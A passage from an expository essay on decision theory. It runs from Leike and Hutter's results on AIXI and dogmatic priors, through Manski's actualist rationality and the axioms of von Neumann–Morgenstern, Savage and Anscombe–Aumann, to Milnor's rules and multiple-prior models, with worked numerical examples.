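*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a general result of this kind. It studies AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a prior over all computable environments, roughly those a computer program could generate, and it maximises expected discounted reward. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, or admissible. The 2015 paper shows that every policy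 is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

Suppose that some policy σ dominates π. The proof constructs an environment in which π does better than σ. The two policies must act differently somewhere, so take the shortest history that is consistent with both and after which they choose different actions. (Leike and Hutter also require that σ do better than π from that point on in some environment, which ensures that later rewards still count.) Define an environment that replays the observations and rewards of that history whatever the agent does, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise.

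Both policies earn the same rewards during the replay, and afterwards π earns 1 at every step while σ earns nothing. If the rewards at successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the policies first differ at step 3, then π's total reward is higher by 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. The environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action. The environment is therefore in the class, and σ does not dominate π because it does worse there. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment" of π, and π has one for each possible alternative policy. These environments need only finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes.

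Requiring a positive prior does not help much. For any computable policy π, the paper constructs what it calls a dogmatic prior, which gives every computable environment positive probability but still makes the agent follow π. It combines an ordinary prior over all environments with a single environment designed around π. That environment produces the observations and rewards the ordinary prior would predict as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates.

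While the agent follows π, its observations cannot distinguish the two parts, so it never learns that the threat is empty. Suppose the threatening environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary prior. The agent then believes with probability 10/11 that deviating brings zero reward forever, so its expected average reward from deviating is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. It will follow π as long as it expects an average reward of more than 0.1 from doing so. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with this prior will do the same, which is worse than random guessing. For agents with a finite lifetime, they show that every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some positive prior.

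These results depend on how many environments the class contains. The paper gives one exception, where the environments are ergodic Markov decision processes. The agent can always recover from its mistakes there, and if it also looks far enough ahead, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as the best policy for the true environment.

A full ranking can still rule out expected utility where a single choice cannot. In the forager's four-world problem, let b be the expected gain from eating brown caps and w the expected gain from eating white ones. Never eating, eating only brown caps, eating only white caps and always eating then score 0, b, w and b + w. If eating only brown caps ranks above never eating, b is positive, so always eating must rank above eating only white caps. Only 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies are consistent with some prior, although any of the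 four can come first.

### Uses of the full ordering

One reason to want the whole ordering is to predict choices from new option sets. Suppose we know that an agent chose C from A, B and C, and a new policy E = (7, 5) becomes available. E scores 5 + 2p, which is more than C's 1 + 9p if p is below 4/7, so the agent might switch to E or stay with C. If we also know it is indifferent between A and B, then p is 8/9. At that prior C scores 9 and E about 6.8, so we can predict it will stay with C.

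We also need the ordering to predict what an agent does when its best policy is unavailable or the agent fails to find it. Once C and the mixtures are gone, knowing that the agent preferred C does not tell us whether it will take A or B. Leike and Hutter report that no computer program can implement AIXI exactly, so any program can only approximate it. Judging an approximation requires a score for policies that are not optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed such a score in 2007 as a measure of intelligence. It is a policy's expected discounted reward under a prior over all computable environments. This gives a full ordering over policies, but the ordering depends heavily on the prior. The policy that ranks first under one prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score under another.

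An agent may also have to choose a successor. In *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, the retiring leader of an organisation must appoint someone without knowing which decision that person will face. The candidates may all behave in ways the leader would not, so the leader has to rank policies that he or she would never follow.

Suppose a leader maximises its worst case, and a fair coin decides whether its successor chooses from A, B and C or only from A and B. Mixtures are allowed in both cases. If the successor chooses as the leader would, it picks (5.5, 5.5) in the first case and (2, 2) in the second, for an average of (3.75, 3.75). A rival who picks C in the first case and B in the second averages (5.5, 5.5). The leader therefore ranks the rival higher, even though the rival chooses differently than the leader would in both cases. An agent with p =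 2/3 would make the same choices as the rival. The essay's theorem is, roughly, that only expected utility maximisers always avoid such conflicts.

To combine the preferences of several agents, we also need to know more than their favourites. Suppose the two numbers in each vector are now the utilities of two people. From best to worst, the first ranks the policies C, A, B and the second ranks them B, A, C, but both prefer a coin toss between B and C to A. If A were (7, 7) instead of (2, 2), neither person's ranking of the three policies would change, but both would prefer A to the coin toss. To find a good compromise, we therefore need to know how each person ranks the mixtures too.

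*Complete Class* connects this problem with John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, in which weights on people take the place of the prior, as they do for Che and colleagues. The essay also describes a result by Andrew Critch for agents with different beliefs. Under an efficient joint policy, the agents' weights change by Bayes' rule, so those who predict observations better gain influence. For example, if two agents start with equal weights and had assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to what they now observe, their new weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

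A full ordering also shows which axiom an agent violates. The worst-case agent's choices from two option sets conflict with expected utility under any single prior, but we can't tell from those choices alone whether it violates independence or changed its mind between them. Furtado makes a similar point about his policymaker, that two choice problems may show that something is wrong, but only the full preference relation can identify the violated axiom.

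### Manski's case for judging only actual choices

The economist Charles Manski denies that a rational agent needs a full preference ordering. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008; final version published as *Actualist rationality*, 2011), he considers an agent that knows what it wants to maximise but not which world is actual. He says the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage concern someone who already knows how they would choose from every possible option set, and who therefore doesn't need advice. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good result from the crops actually available, not consistency with choices from other option sets.

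Manski therefore proposes that advice should "promote welfare maximization in the choice problem the decision maker actually faces". When the agent has no probabilities for the worlds, he thinks the only rule everyone should accept is never to choose a dominated option. He considers expected utility, the worst-case rule and the minimax-regret rule all acceptable ways of choosing among the rest. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that removing an unchosen option can change which of the others the regret rule selects, as removing C did above. Manski replies that Chernoff never showed that this makes anyone worse off.

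He even defends intransitive choices. Suppose a farmer has three fields. The first can hold corn or soy, the second can hold soy or lie fallow, and the third can hold corn or lie fallow. In one kind of season, corn earns 2 per field and soy loses 1. In the other, corn loses 1 and soy earns 2. A fallow field earns 0. If the farmer plants corn in the first field and soy in the second and leaves the third fallow, the choices form a cycle: corn over soy, soy over fallow, fallow over corn. But the farm earns 1 in either season, and no deterministic plan dominates this one. Every plan without a cycle has a worst case of 0 or less.

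Randomising changes the result. Planting corn, soy and corn in the three fields earns 3 in the first kind of season and 0 in the second, while soy, soy and corn earns 0 and 3. A coin toss between these two plans has an expected profit of 1.5 in either season, which is more than the 1 that the intransitive plan earns. So if the farmer can toss a coin and cares only about expected profit within each season, Manski's own rule against dominated options excludes the intransitive plan.

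Manski can reply that the coin toss may leave the farmer with nothing, whereas the intransitive plan earns 1 for certain. Even when an agent knows the probabilities, he does not require it to maximise expected utility, only to respect stochastic dominance. Here that means never choosing a plan if another is no more likely to fall short of any profit level and less likely to fall short of at least one. Neither the coin toss nor the intransitive plan dominates the other in this sense. The disagreement is therefore about using expected utility within each world, which complete class theorems assume.

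*Complete Class* agrees with much of Manski's position. Demski, too, sees no consequentialist reason to make actual decisions consistent with thought experiments. He disagrees with Manski's dismissal of complete class theorems as another bad argument, because in his view they meet Manski's concerns almost exactly. The theorems support Bayes-optimal policies because the alternatives do worse in the decision at hand. But an argument that uses only the decision at hand can't determine how the agent should rank the options it rejects, or whether it should have the same prior next time.

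Manski's standard does cover some choices between option sets, because an agent may have to commit in advance. He gives the example of a trading program whose author must specify what it will do in each situation. In the farmer's version, only one of the three fields will be available, and the farmer must decide beforehand what to do with each. Manski finds that all eight possible plans are undominated, including the intransitive ones.

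That result depends on treating the choice of field as another unknown that might be related to the season. The intransitive plan is Bayes-optimal if, for example, the probability of a good season for corn is 0.6 when the first field is available, 0.5 when the second is, and 0.2 when the third is. If the choice of field is unrelated to the season, no prior makes the plan optimal, because preferring corn to soy requires that probability to be at least 1/2 and preferring fallow to corn requires it to be at most 1/3. As with the forager, dividing the worlds more finely makes a strange policy admissible.

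Choosing a successor is also an actual choice, and its outcome depends on the option sets that the successor may face. Manski accepts that future choices matter if the agent expects them. He uses this against the money pump argument, saying that an agent that foresees the whole series of trades should treat it as one decision. By the same reasoning, the worst-case leader can choose the rival successor without being inconsistent in the choice it actually faces. It must still compare policies that it would not follow itself, but only those of the available candidates.

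His view is less useful for predicting what an agent will do. Manski writes that someone who accepts it would predict that people avoid dominated options, but would take no position on whether they choose transitively among the rest. If A, B and C are available without mixtures, this prediction allows any of the three. The view also gives an arbitrator no way to combine two people's preferences over compromises that neither has ever had the chance to choose.

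## Axioms for the whole ordering, 1944 to 1963

Manski objects that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage assume an agent can already rank every option, including options it will never have. But this assumption also makes them stronger than a complete class theorem. If an agent's ordering over all mixed policies meets the four standard axioms and respects dominance, then one prior reproduces the whole ordering and explains the agent's choice from every option set.

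### Mixed policies as lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of utility in 1944 and added the proof in the second edition of their book in 1947. It concerns lotteries over a finite list of consequences. The University of Pittsburgh's *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), a set of lecture slides, states the theorem as an equivalence. An ordering over all these lotteries is complete, transitive, independent and continuous if and only if there is a function V on the consequences such that the agent ranks each lottery L by

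V(L) = Σₓ L(x) · V(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives consequence x.

A mixed policy is a lottery whose prizes are pure policies, so we can apply the theorem with policies in place of consequences. Suppose we know only how the agent from the first section, with p = 2/3, ranks mixtures of A = (2, 2), B = (1, 10) and C = (10, 1). It ranks C first and A last, and is indifferent between B and the mixture that picks C with probability 0.4 and A with probability 0.6. If we set V(C) = 1 and V(A) = 0, then V(B) = 0.4.

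We can now find the value of any mixed policy by substitution. In an even mixture of B and C, we can replace B with the mixture that matches it, and independence implies that the agent is indifferent to the change. The new mixture yields C with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and A otherwise, so the original mixture has the value 0.7. Every mixed policy reduces to a mixture of A and C in this way, and independence implies that the agent prefers a higher probability of C.

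None of this uses the utility vectors. An agent with V(A) = 1 and V(B) = V(C) = 0 satisfies all four axioms, yet it prefers A to a coin toss between B and C. The coin toss averages 5.5 in each world where A yields 2.

### Adding dominance

To exclude such agents, we need a condition that connects the ordering to the utility vectors. The dominance axiom requires the agent to prefer one policy to another whenever the first dominates the second, and to be indifferent between policies with the same utility vector.

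Suppose there are finitely many worlds and the agent ranks all mixtures of some set of policies. Its ordering satisfies the four axioms and the dominance axiom if and only if there is a prior p, positive in every world, such that the agent weakly prefers π to π′ exactly when

Σ p(w) u(π, w) ≥ Σ p(w) u(π′, w).

It is easy to check that ranking by expected utility under a positive prior satisfies all five axioms. The proof in the other direction starts with the function V from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Because the agent is indifferent between policies with the same vector, V depends only on the vector. It also turns mixtures into averages, and any function on a convex set that does so has the form

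V(s) = k + Σ n(w) s(w)

for some constants k and n(w), where s(w) is the vector's entry for world w.

Suppose for now that the available vectors don't all lie in one hyperplane (a line, when there are two worlds). The set of available vectors then has an interior point. Slightly raising this point's entry for world w gives another available vector, which dominates the first. V must therefore rise, so n(w) is positive. Dividing each n(w) by their sum gives the prior.

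If all the vectors lie in one hyperplane, different constants can give the same ordering, and some of them may be negative. For example, if the only options are B, C and their mixtures, the two utilities always add up to 11. The constants n = (1, −1) fit an agent that prefers C. Adding 2 to both constants raises every score by 22, so the ordering stays the same. The new constants are n = (3, 1), which give a prior of 3/4 on world 1. Stiemke's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, implies that positive constants giving the same ordering always exist.

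For the agent with V(C) = 1, V(B) = 0.4 and V(A) = 0, the three equations give n = (2/15, 1/15) and k = −0.4. Dividing n by its sum, 3/15, gives the prior (2/3, 1/3). For the agent that puts A first, the same equations give −1/7 for both worlds, so no prior fits. The dominance axiom also excludes some agents whose ranking of the three policies could come from a prior. For example, priors above 8/9 rank C first, A second and B last, but the axiom requires an agent with that ranking to place A less than a ninth of the way from B to C, because any mixture of B and C with C's share between 1/9 and 8/9 dominates A.

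In *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013) prove a version that also derives the utilities. Their agent ranks mixtures of actions, where each action has a definite consequence in each world. They assume that for every consequence, some action produces it in every world, and they use the agent's ranking of lotteries over these "sure actions" to find one utility function for consequences. Their dominance axiom requires only weak preference, so their prior may give some worlds zero probability.

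Battigalli and colleagues distinguish feasible actions from conceivable ones and assume only that the agent can rank the conceivable ones, so the agent does not have to be able to carry out every mixture. The complete class theorem does require the mixtures to be available.

The new theorem also excludes some choices that the complete class theorem allows. One is the forecast of 0 in Taylor's example. It is admissible but not Bayes-optimal for any positive prior, so no ordering that satisfies the five axioms can rank it first.

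In a 1971 preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) wrote that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he added that he did not mean such words with mathematical finality. The theorem shows that the argument also needs the independence axiom. An agent that maximises its worst case can always choose admissible policies and still have no single prior, because its ordering violates independence. To argue that this agent is irrational, one has to defend independence for choices between mixed policies. Complete class theorems don't assume independence across worlds, although expected utility within each world already depends on it.

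### When the ordering fixes the prior

Given the utility vectors, the prior is unique if the differences between available vectors span every dimension. This requires at least one more policy than there are worlds. With A, B and C, the differences B − A = (−1, 8) and C − A = (8, −1) are not multiples of each other, so these three policies are enough for two worlds. If two priors represent the same ordering, the von Neumann–Morgenstern uniqueness clause implies that their scores differ only by a positive factor and a constant. When the differences span every dimension, the priors must then be proportional, and they are equal because each sums to 1.

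Suppose we add a third world in which A, B and C all have utility 4. The ordering still shows that world 1 is twice as probable as world 2, but the third world could have probability 0.01 or 0.99. All the policies being compared do equally well there, so the probability the agent assigns to that world never affects the ranking.

Dividing worlds more finely can have the same effect. The forager's four policies identify the prior when there are two worlds, edible and poisonous. When the colour of the cap is part of the world, there are four worlds, but the policies' vectors span only two dimensions. Only the expected gains from eating brown caps and from eating white caps matter, and only their ratio. Two quite different priors give the same ordering of all mixtures:

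| World | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Edible, brown | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Edible, white | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Poisonous, brown | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Poisonous, white | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Under the first prior, eating brown caps gains 10 × 0.50 − 40 × 0.05 = 3 and eating white caps loses 8. Under the second, eating brown caps gains 1.5 and eating white caps loses 4. Both priors give the same ordering, but the first forager thinks the mushroom is poisonous with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.25.

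Battigalli and colleagues obtain a unique prior by assuming that the agent can also rank all bets and isn't indifferent between everything. A bet on an event gives one consequence if the event happens and another if it does not. For example, the forager would have to compare getting a good meal if the mushroom is poisonous and white, and going hungry otherwise, with getting the same meal under some other condition. In their finance example, an investor ranks portfolios. A sure action exists for every amount of money only if there is a risk-free portfolio, and all bets exist only if the market is complete, meaning that for every pattern of payments across the worlds, some portfolio produces it.

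Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 has the same structure, with people instead of worlds. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does society's. Harsanyi showed that if society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, its utility is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, we can take all the weights to be positive. In both theorems, independence makes the overall score linear, and the requirement to follow unanimous preferences makes the weights positive. But nobody treats the weights on people as probabilities, and their size depends on the unit used to measure each person's utility. The weights on worlds depend on units in the same way, a difficulty we return to at the end of this section.

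### Savage's acts

Savage's theorem of 1954 assumes neither utilities nor known probabilities. The agent ranks acts, which are functions from worlds to consequences. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, Wallace (2002) divides Savage's axioms into principles of rationality and structure axioms. The structure axioms make the mathematics work, for example by ruling out infinitely valuable consequences, and Wallace finds them less self-evident than the principles of rationality.

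Several of the rationality axioms resemble those above. The agent's ordering is complete and transitive, and it respects dominance. The sure-thing principle replaces independence. Under this principle, if two acts have the same consequences in some set of worlds, their ranking doesn't depend on what those consequences are. Suppose two acts both lead to hunger if the mushroom is poisonous. If both led to poisoning in that case instead, their order would have to stay the same.

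Savage derives probabilities from preferences between bets. The agent considers one event more probable than another if it would rather have a prize depend on the first event than on the second. One of Savage's axioms ensures that changing the prizes doesn't change this comparison. These comparisons rank events by probability but don't yet give them numerical probabilities.

A structure axiom then makes it possible to assign numerical probabilities. It implies that the agent can divide the worlds into as many equally probable pieces as it likes. If we divide them into 1,000 pieces, each has probability 1/1,000. An event that contains 666 of the pieces and fits inside 667 of them must have a probability between 0.666 and 0.667. Finer divisions narrow this range to a single number.

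Once events have probabilities, each act with finitely many consequences corresponds to a lottery. Savage then shows that the ordering satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and uses their theorem to derive the utilities. Fishburn notes in a review of such theories that their 1944 theory does not address subjective probability but is still part of Savage's derivation. A final axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences and implies that utility is bounded.

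An agent with only two worlds cannot satisfy the structure axiom. The axiom implies that if the agent prefers B to A, we can divide the worlds into pieces small enough that the agent still prefers B after we change A on any one of them. With p = 2/3, B scores 4 and A scores 2. But raising A's utility in world 2 from 2 to 10 raises its score to 4.67, above B's, and world 2 cannot be divided further. Adding ten fair coin tosses to the description of each world gives 2,048 worlds, none with a probability above 0.0007. The same change in one of them raises A's score by less than 0.006. But the axiom applies to every pair of acts, however close their scores, so no finite number of tosses is enough.

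Savage also needs the agent to rank every function from worlds to consequences. If each world determines what the agent observes, then every policy is such a function, but not every such function is a policy. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Savage's axioms also require the cook to rank an act that produces a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and ruins the other five if it is good. Battigalli and colleagues remark that it is easier to imagine tossing a coin to decide where to break the egg than to imagine such an act.

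The number of such acts grows quickly with the number of worlds and consequences. With four worlds and three consequences (a meal, hunger and poisoning), the forager has four policies, but there are 81 Savage acts. Of these, 45 are bets or have the same consequence in every world. Battigalli and colleagues calculate that ten worlds and ten consequences give about 46,000 bets and 10 billion acts.

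Some of these acts may make no sense, because a state of the world can itself be good or bad. Wallace reports the philosopher James Joyce's objection about the state in which the Earth is destroyed. It is hard to see what consequence an act could assign to that state to make it harmless.

### Anscombe and Aumann's two kinds of lottery

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the derivation by giving the agent lotteries with known probabilities as well as uncertain worlds. They compared the lotteries to a roulette wheel and the uncertain worlds to a horse race. An act in their theory assigns a lottery over consequences to each world, so the race determines which lottery the agent gets and the wheel determines the prize.

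Policies with observations already have this form if the agent knows how probable each observation is in each world. If the forager eats only brown caps, the cap's colour plays the role of the roulette wheel. The result in the edible world is a meal with probability 0.9 and hunger with probability 0.1, while in the poisonous world it is poisoning with probability 0.2 and hunger with probability 0.8.

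As HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* points out, the first four axioms are analogues of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. To mix two acts, we mix their lotteries within each world. The four axioms imply that the agent ranks each act f by a sum of the form

V(f) = Σ f(c | w) · v(w, c),

where the sum runs over all worlds w and consequences c, and f(c | w) is the probability that f leads to c in w. Each number v(w, c) combines how probable the world is with how good the consequence is there. Suppose the forager's numbers are these:

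| | Meal | Hunger | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | 9 | 0 | −36 |
| Poisonous | 1 | 0 | −4 |

Eating only brown caps then scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.2 × (−4) = 7.3, and never eating scores 0.

Another axiom, state independence, separates probability from utility by requiring the agent to rank lotteries over consequences the same way in every world it considers possible. Each row of the table is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for these lotteries, so if the rankings agree, the rows can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Here the first row is nine times the second. Anscombe and Aumann therefore assign probability 0.9 to the edible world and 0.1 to the poisonous world, and utilities of 10, 0 and −40 to the consequences. If poisoning had the value −10 in the second row, no single utility function for consequences would fit both rows.

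A more direct way to find the prior is to offer the agent a choice between a prize that it gets only if the mushroom is edible and a lottery that gives the same prize with probability q whether or not the mushroom is edible. The value of q at which the agent is indifferent is its probability that the mushroom is edible.

Anscombe and Aumann's theory works with finitely many worlds, unlike Savage's, but the agent must still rank every assignment of lotteries to worlds, including one that guarantees a meal from a poisonous mushroom. Randomising over the available actions doesn't supply the missing acts, since Battigalli and colleagues prove that mixtures of those actions produce all of Anscombe and Aumann's acts only if the unmixed actions already produce all of Savage's.

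In terms of utility, the forager's acts in this theory would fill a square whose sides run from −40 to 10. The four policies and their mixtures fill a parallelogram with about 11% of the square's area. The hypothetical acts are needed to derive the utilities. But once the utilities are given, the ordering within the parallelogram is enough to determine the prior, and the prior determines the ranking of everything else in the square.

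| Theorem | What the agent must rank | Whether real policies supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, for policies | All mixtures of the policies | Yes, if the agent can randomise |
| Dominance and independence, utilities given | The same; for a unique prior, the vectors must also span every dimension | Often, if the worlds are few |
| Battigalli and colleagues | Mixtures that include sure actions; for a unique prior, also all bets | Only in special cases, such as complete markets |
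| Anscombe–Aumann | Every assignment of lotteries to worlds | Rarely |
| Savage | Every assignment of consequences to worlds that can be divided without limit | Rarely |

An agent that mixes policies tosses its coin before the world is revealed, whereas the roulette wheel in Anscombe and Aumann's framework spins afterwards. They assume that the order makes no difference. Battigalli and colleagues argue that it cannot matter in their setting if the agent is committed to whichever policy the coin selects and cares only about the probability of each consequence in each world. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) defines mixtures of acts from the agent's own preferences, so mixture axioms don't need objective lotteries.

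### Milnor's games against Nature

The mathematician John Milnor used the same method to study several rival orderings in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum that appeared as a book chapter in 1954. He considered an agent that knows the utility of each option in each world but has no information about which world is actual. The options are the rows of a table and the worlds are its columns. Milnor characterised four rules for ranking the rows: treating the worlds as equally probable, maximising the worst case, minimising the largest regret, and a rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that averages an option's best and worst cases with fixed weights. If the best case has weight 0.3, Hurwicz's rule assigns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 to both B and C, and 2 to A.

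One axiom separates expected utility from worst-case choice. It requires the ranking of options to stay the same when every option's utility in one world changes by the same amount. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this bonus invariance and explain that a bonus or penalty from Nature should not affect the choice, because the agent gets it whichever option it chooses. They note that the worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule both violate the axiom.

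For example, a worst-case agent prefers A = (2, 2) to B = (1, 10). Adding 5 to both payoffs in world 1 gives (7, 2) and (6, 10), and the agent now prefers the second. The same change raises the expected utility of both options by 5p, where p is the probability of world 1, so an expected utility maximiser's preference stays the same.

Independence implies bonus invariance if multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't affect the ranking. For example, mixing A and B equally with a policy whose vector is (5, 0) gives (3.5, 1) and (3, 5), which are half of A's and B's vectors with the bonus. The worst-case agent's preference reverses here too.

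Milnor's rules also satisfy a symmetry axiom: relabelling the worlds must make no difference. B and C must therefore rank equally. Together with bonus invariance, symmetry forces the agent to treat the worlds as equally probable. For example, B = (1, 10) and F = (5, 6) have the same total. Subtracting 1 from both utilities in world 1 and 6 from both in world 2 turns them into (0, 4) and (4, 0), which tie by symmetry, so B and F tie as well. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals. An option with a larger total ranks higher because it has more utility in every world than some option that ties with the other. An agent with a prior of 2/3 satisfies bonus invariance but not symmetry, so Milnor's axioms exclude it.

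Wallace derives a unique prior, without assuming symmetry, from dominance and additivity, a more general version of bonus invariance. Additivity mainly requires that a preference between two bets not change if the agent also receives a third. Wallace admits that this is implausible for most goods. Someone may prefer €100,000 to a wonderful cruise but, after becoming a billionaire, prefer the cruise. The objection is weaker for Milnor's tables because their entries are already utilities.

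The equal-probability rule violates another of Milnor's axioms, column duplication, which requires that adding an exact copy of a world to the table make no difference. The reason for the axiom is that an ignorant agent has no reason to care how finely the possibilities are divided. With a copy of world 2, B becomes (1, 10, 10) and C becomes (10, 1, 1), so their averages change from 5.5 each to 7 and 4. Their worst cases both remain 1, so a rule that compares only worst cases still ranks them equally. An agent with a definite prior can satisfy the axiom by dividing world 2's probability between the copies, but this again means treating worlds differently.

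*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents a simplified version of a theorem by Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. Suppose the ordering is transitive, respects weak dominance, ignores the labels of worlds (symmetry), and doesn't change when we merge worlds that neither option distinguishes (column duplication). Then the ordering depends only on each option's best and worst cases.

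The proof for three worlds starts with the options (1, 1, 10) and (10, 10, 1). Each has equal values in the first two worlds, so we can merge those worlds. This leaves (1, 10) and (10, 1), which tie by symmetry. Relabelling the worlds turns (10, 10, 1) into (1, 10, 10), so (1, 1, 10) ties with (1, 10, 10). By weak dominance, every option between them, such as (1, 4, 10), ties with both. But (1, 10, 10) also dominates (1, 1, 10), so an agent that always strictly prefers dominating options cannot satisfy all these axioms.

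The worst-case rule follows if the agent also never ranks a mixture of equally good options below those options. With 100 worlds, for example, an option that yields 10 in one world and 1 in the rest has the same best and worst cases as B, so it is as good as B. There are 100 such options, one for each world, and they are all equally good. An even mixture of them yields 1.09 in every world, so a certain 1.09 must be at least as good as B. With more worlds this figure approaches 1, so if the ordering is continuous, B can be worth no more than 1, its worst case.

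Battigalli and colleagues replace Milnor's conditions for this rule with a single axiom, which they consider simpler and more intuitive. For an agent whose ordering is continuous and respects dominance, the axiom requires that a lottery with the same prospects in every world beat any option that does worse in at least one world. This makes it easier to see how extreme the rule is, since a sure utility of 1.01 must beat B, which yields 1 in one world and 10 in the other.

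The minimax-regret rule satisfies bonus invariance and column duplication but violates row adjunction, the axiom that adding a new option must not change the ranking of the old ones. In the previous section, adding C changed that ranking.

### Probability or unit of utility

The dominance and independence theorem gives a unique prior only because we took the utility vectors as given. As doubling the utilities in world 1 showed in the previous section, a change of unit in one world leaves the ordering unchanged if we divide that world's weight by the same factor. If the factor for world 1 is k, the new prior for that world is

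p′ = (p/k) / (p/k + 1 − p).

For the agent with p = 2/3, this equals 2/(2 + k):

| Factor for world 1 | A, B, C | Prior on world 1 | Scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1, 2), (0.5, 10), (5, 1) | 4/5 | 1.2, 2.4, 4.2 |
| 1 | (2, 2), (1, 10), (10, 1) | 2/3 | 2, 4, 7 |
| 2 | (4, 2), (2, 10), (20, 1) | 1/2 | 3, 6, 10.5 |
| 8 | (16, 2), (8, 10), (80, 1) | 1/5 | 4.8, 9.6, 16.8 |

The scores in each row are 2, 4 and 7 multiplied by a common number, so all four rows represent the same ordering of A, B, C and their mixtures. With a suitable factor, we can give world 1 any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to every utility in one world, as with Nature's bonus, doesn't change the ordering either. The ordering therefore identifies the prior only if we know how a unit of utility in one world compares with a unit in another. Harsanyi's weights on people depend on a similar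 comparison between people.

Savage, like Anscombe and Aumann, fixes the units by assuming that each consequence has the same utility in every world. Their state-independence axioms don't justify this assumption, because they concern only the agent's ranking within each world, which a change of unit preserves. In the forager's table, the entries 9 and 1 for a meal are each probability times utility. They could be 0.9 × 10 and 0.1 × 10, or 0.5 × 18 and 0.5 × 2, and both readings satisfy every axiom. On the second reading, the forager thinks the two worlds are equally likely but cares nine times as much about what happens in the edible one.

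Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calls the assumption of state-independent utilities "arbitrary and untestable", and adds that utility scale factors that vary with the world have exactly the same effects as beliefs. Suppose a farmer thinks a good and a bad harvest equally likely but values every euro twice as much after a bad one. The farmer will give up as much as €2 after a good harvest for €1 after a bad one. Someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks a bad harvest has probability 2/3 will make the same trade. Both prefer more money to less whatever the harvest, so both satisfy the state-independence axiom, and it cannot be used to distinguish them.

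Their choices also match after they learn something. Suppose the agent in the example makes an observation that is four times as likely in world 2 as in world 1. By Bayes' rule, a prior of 2/3 on world 1 falls to 1/3, and A, B and C then score 2, 7 and 4. On the reading with doubled utilities, the prior falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and the scores are 2.4, 8.4 and 4.8. On both readings, the ordering changes to B first, then C, then A.

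We can use any of the readings to predict how the agent ranks a new policy, provided we measure the policy's utilities in the units that reading uses. With the original units, E = (7, 5) scores 6.3, between B and C. With world 1's utilities doubled, E becomes (14, 5) and scores 9.5, again between B and C. The choice of reading matters if we want to know what the agent believes or to combine its probabilities with someone else's.

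Sometimes the setting justifies a common unit. In Wallace's case the worlds are mostly readings on a measuring device, and it is reasonable to assume that an agent cares about the reading only because of the payment attached to it. That assumption may not hold for a forager, since poisoning might matter more in a world with no doctor nearby.

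## Orderings that no single prior represents, 1986 to 2025

The theorems of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann give the agent one prior, but some common preferences fit no single prior. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single prior explains this, because it would have to give red and black each a probability below 1/2 in the second urn, and the two probabilities must sum to 1.

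Two papers that circulated in 1986 use a set of priors to describe agents whose preferences no single prior represents. In one, published as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), Bewley drops completeness and keeps independence. In the other, published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness and weaken independence.

Suppose the agent's set contains every prior that gives world 1 a probability p from 1/4 to 3/4. The policies A = (2, 2), B = (1, 10) and C = (10, 1) then have these expected utilities:

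| Policy | p = 1/4 | p = 1/2 | p = 3/4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 7.75 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| C | 3.25 | 5.5 | 7.75 | 3.25 |
| Even mixture of B and C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Under Bewley's rule, the agent prefers one policy to another if every prior in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. It prefers B and C to A, but it cannot rank B against C, or either against their even mixture. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the agent ranks policies by the last column, which puts the even mixture first, B and C tied for second, and A last.

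### Preference when every prior agrees

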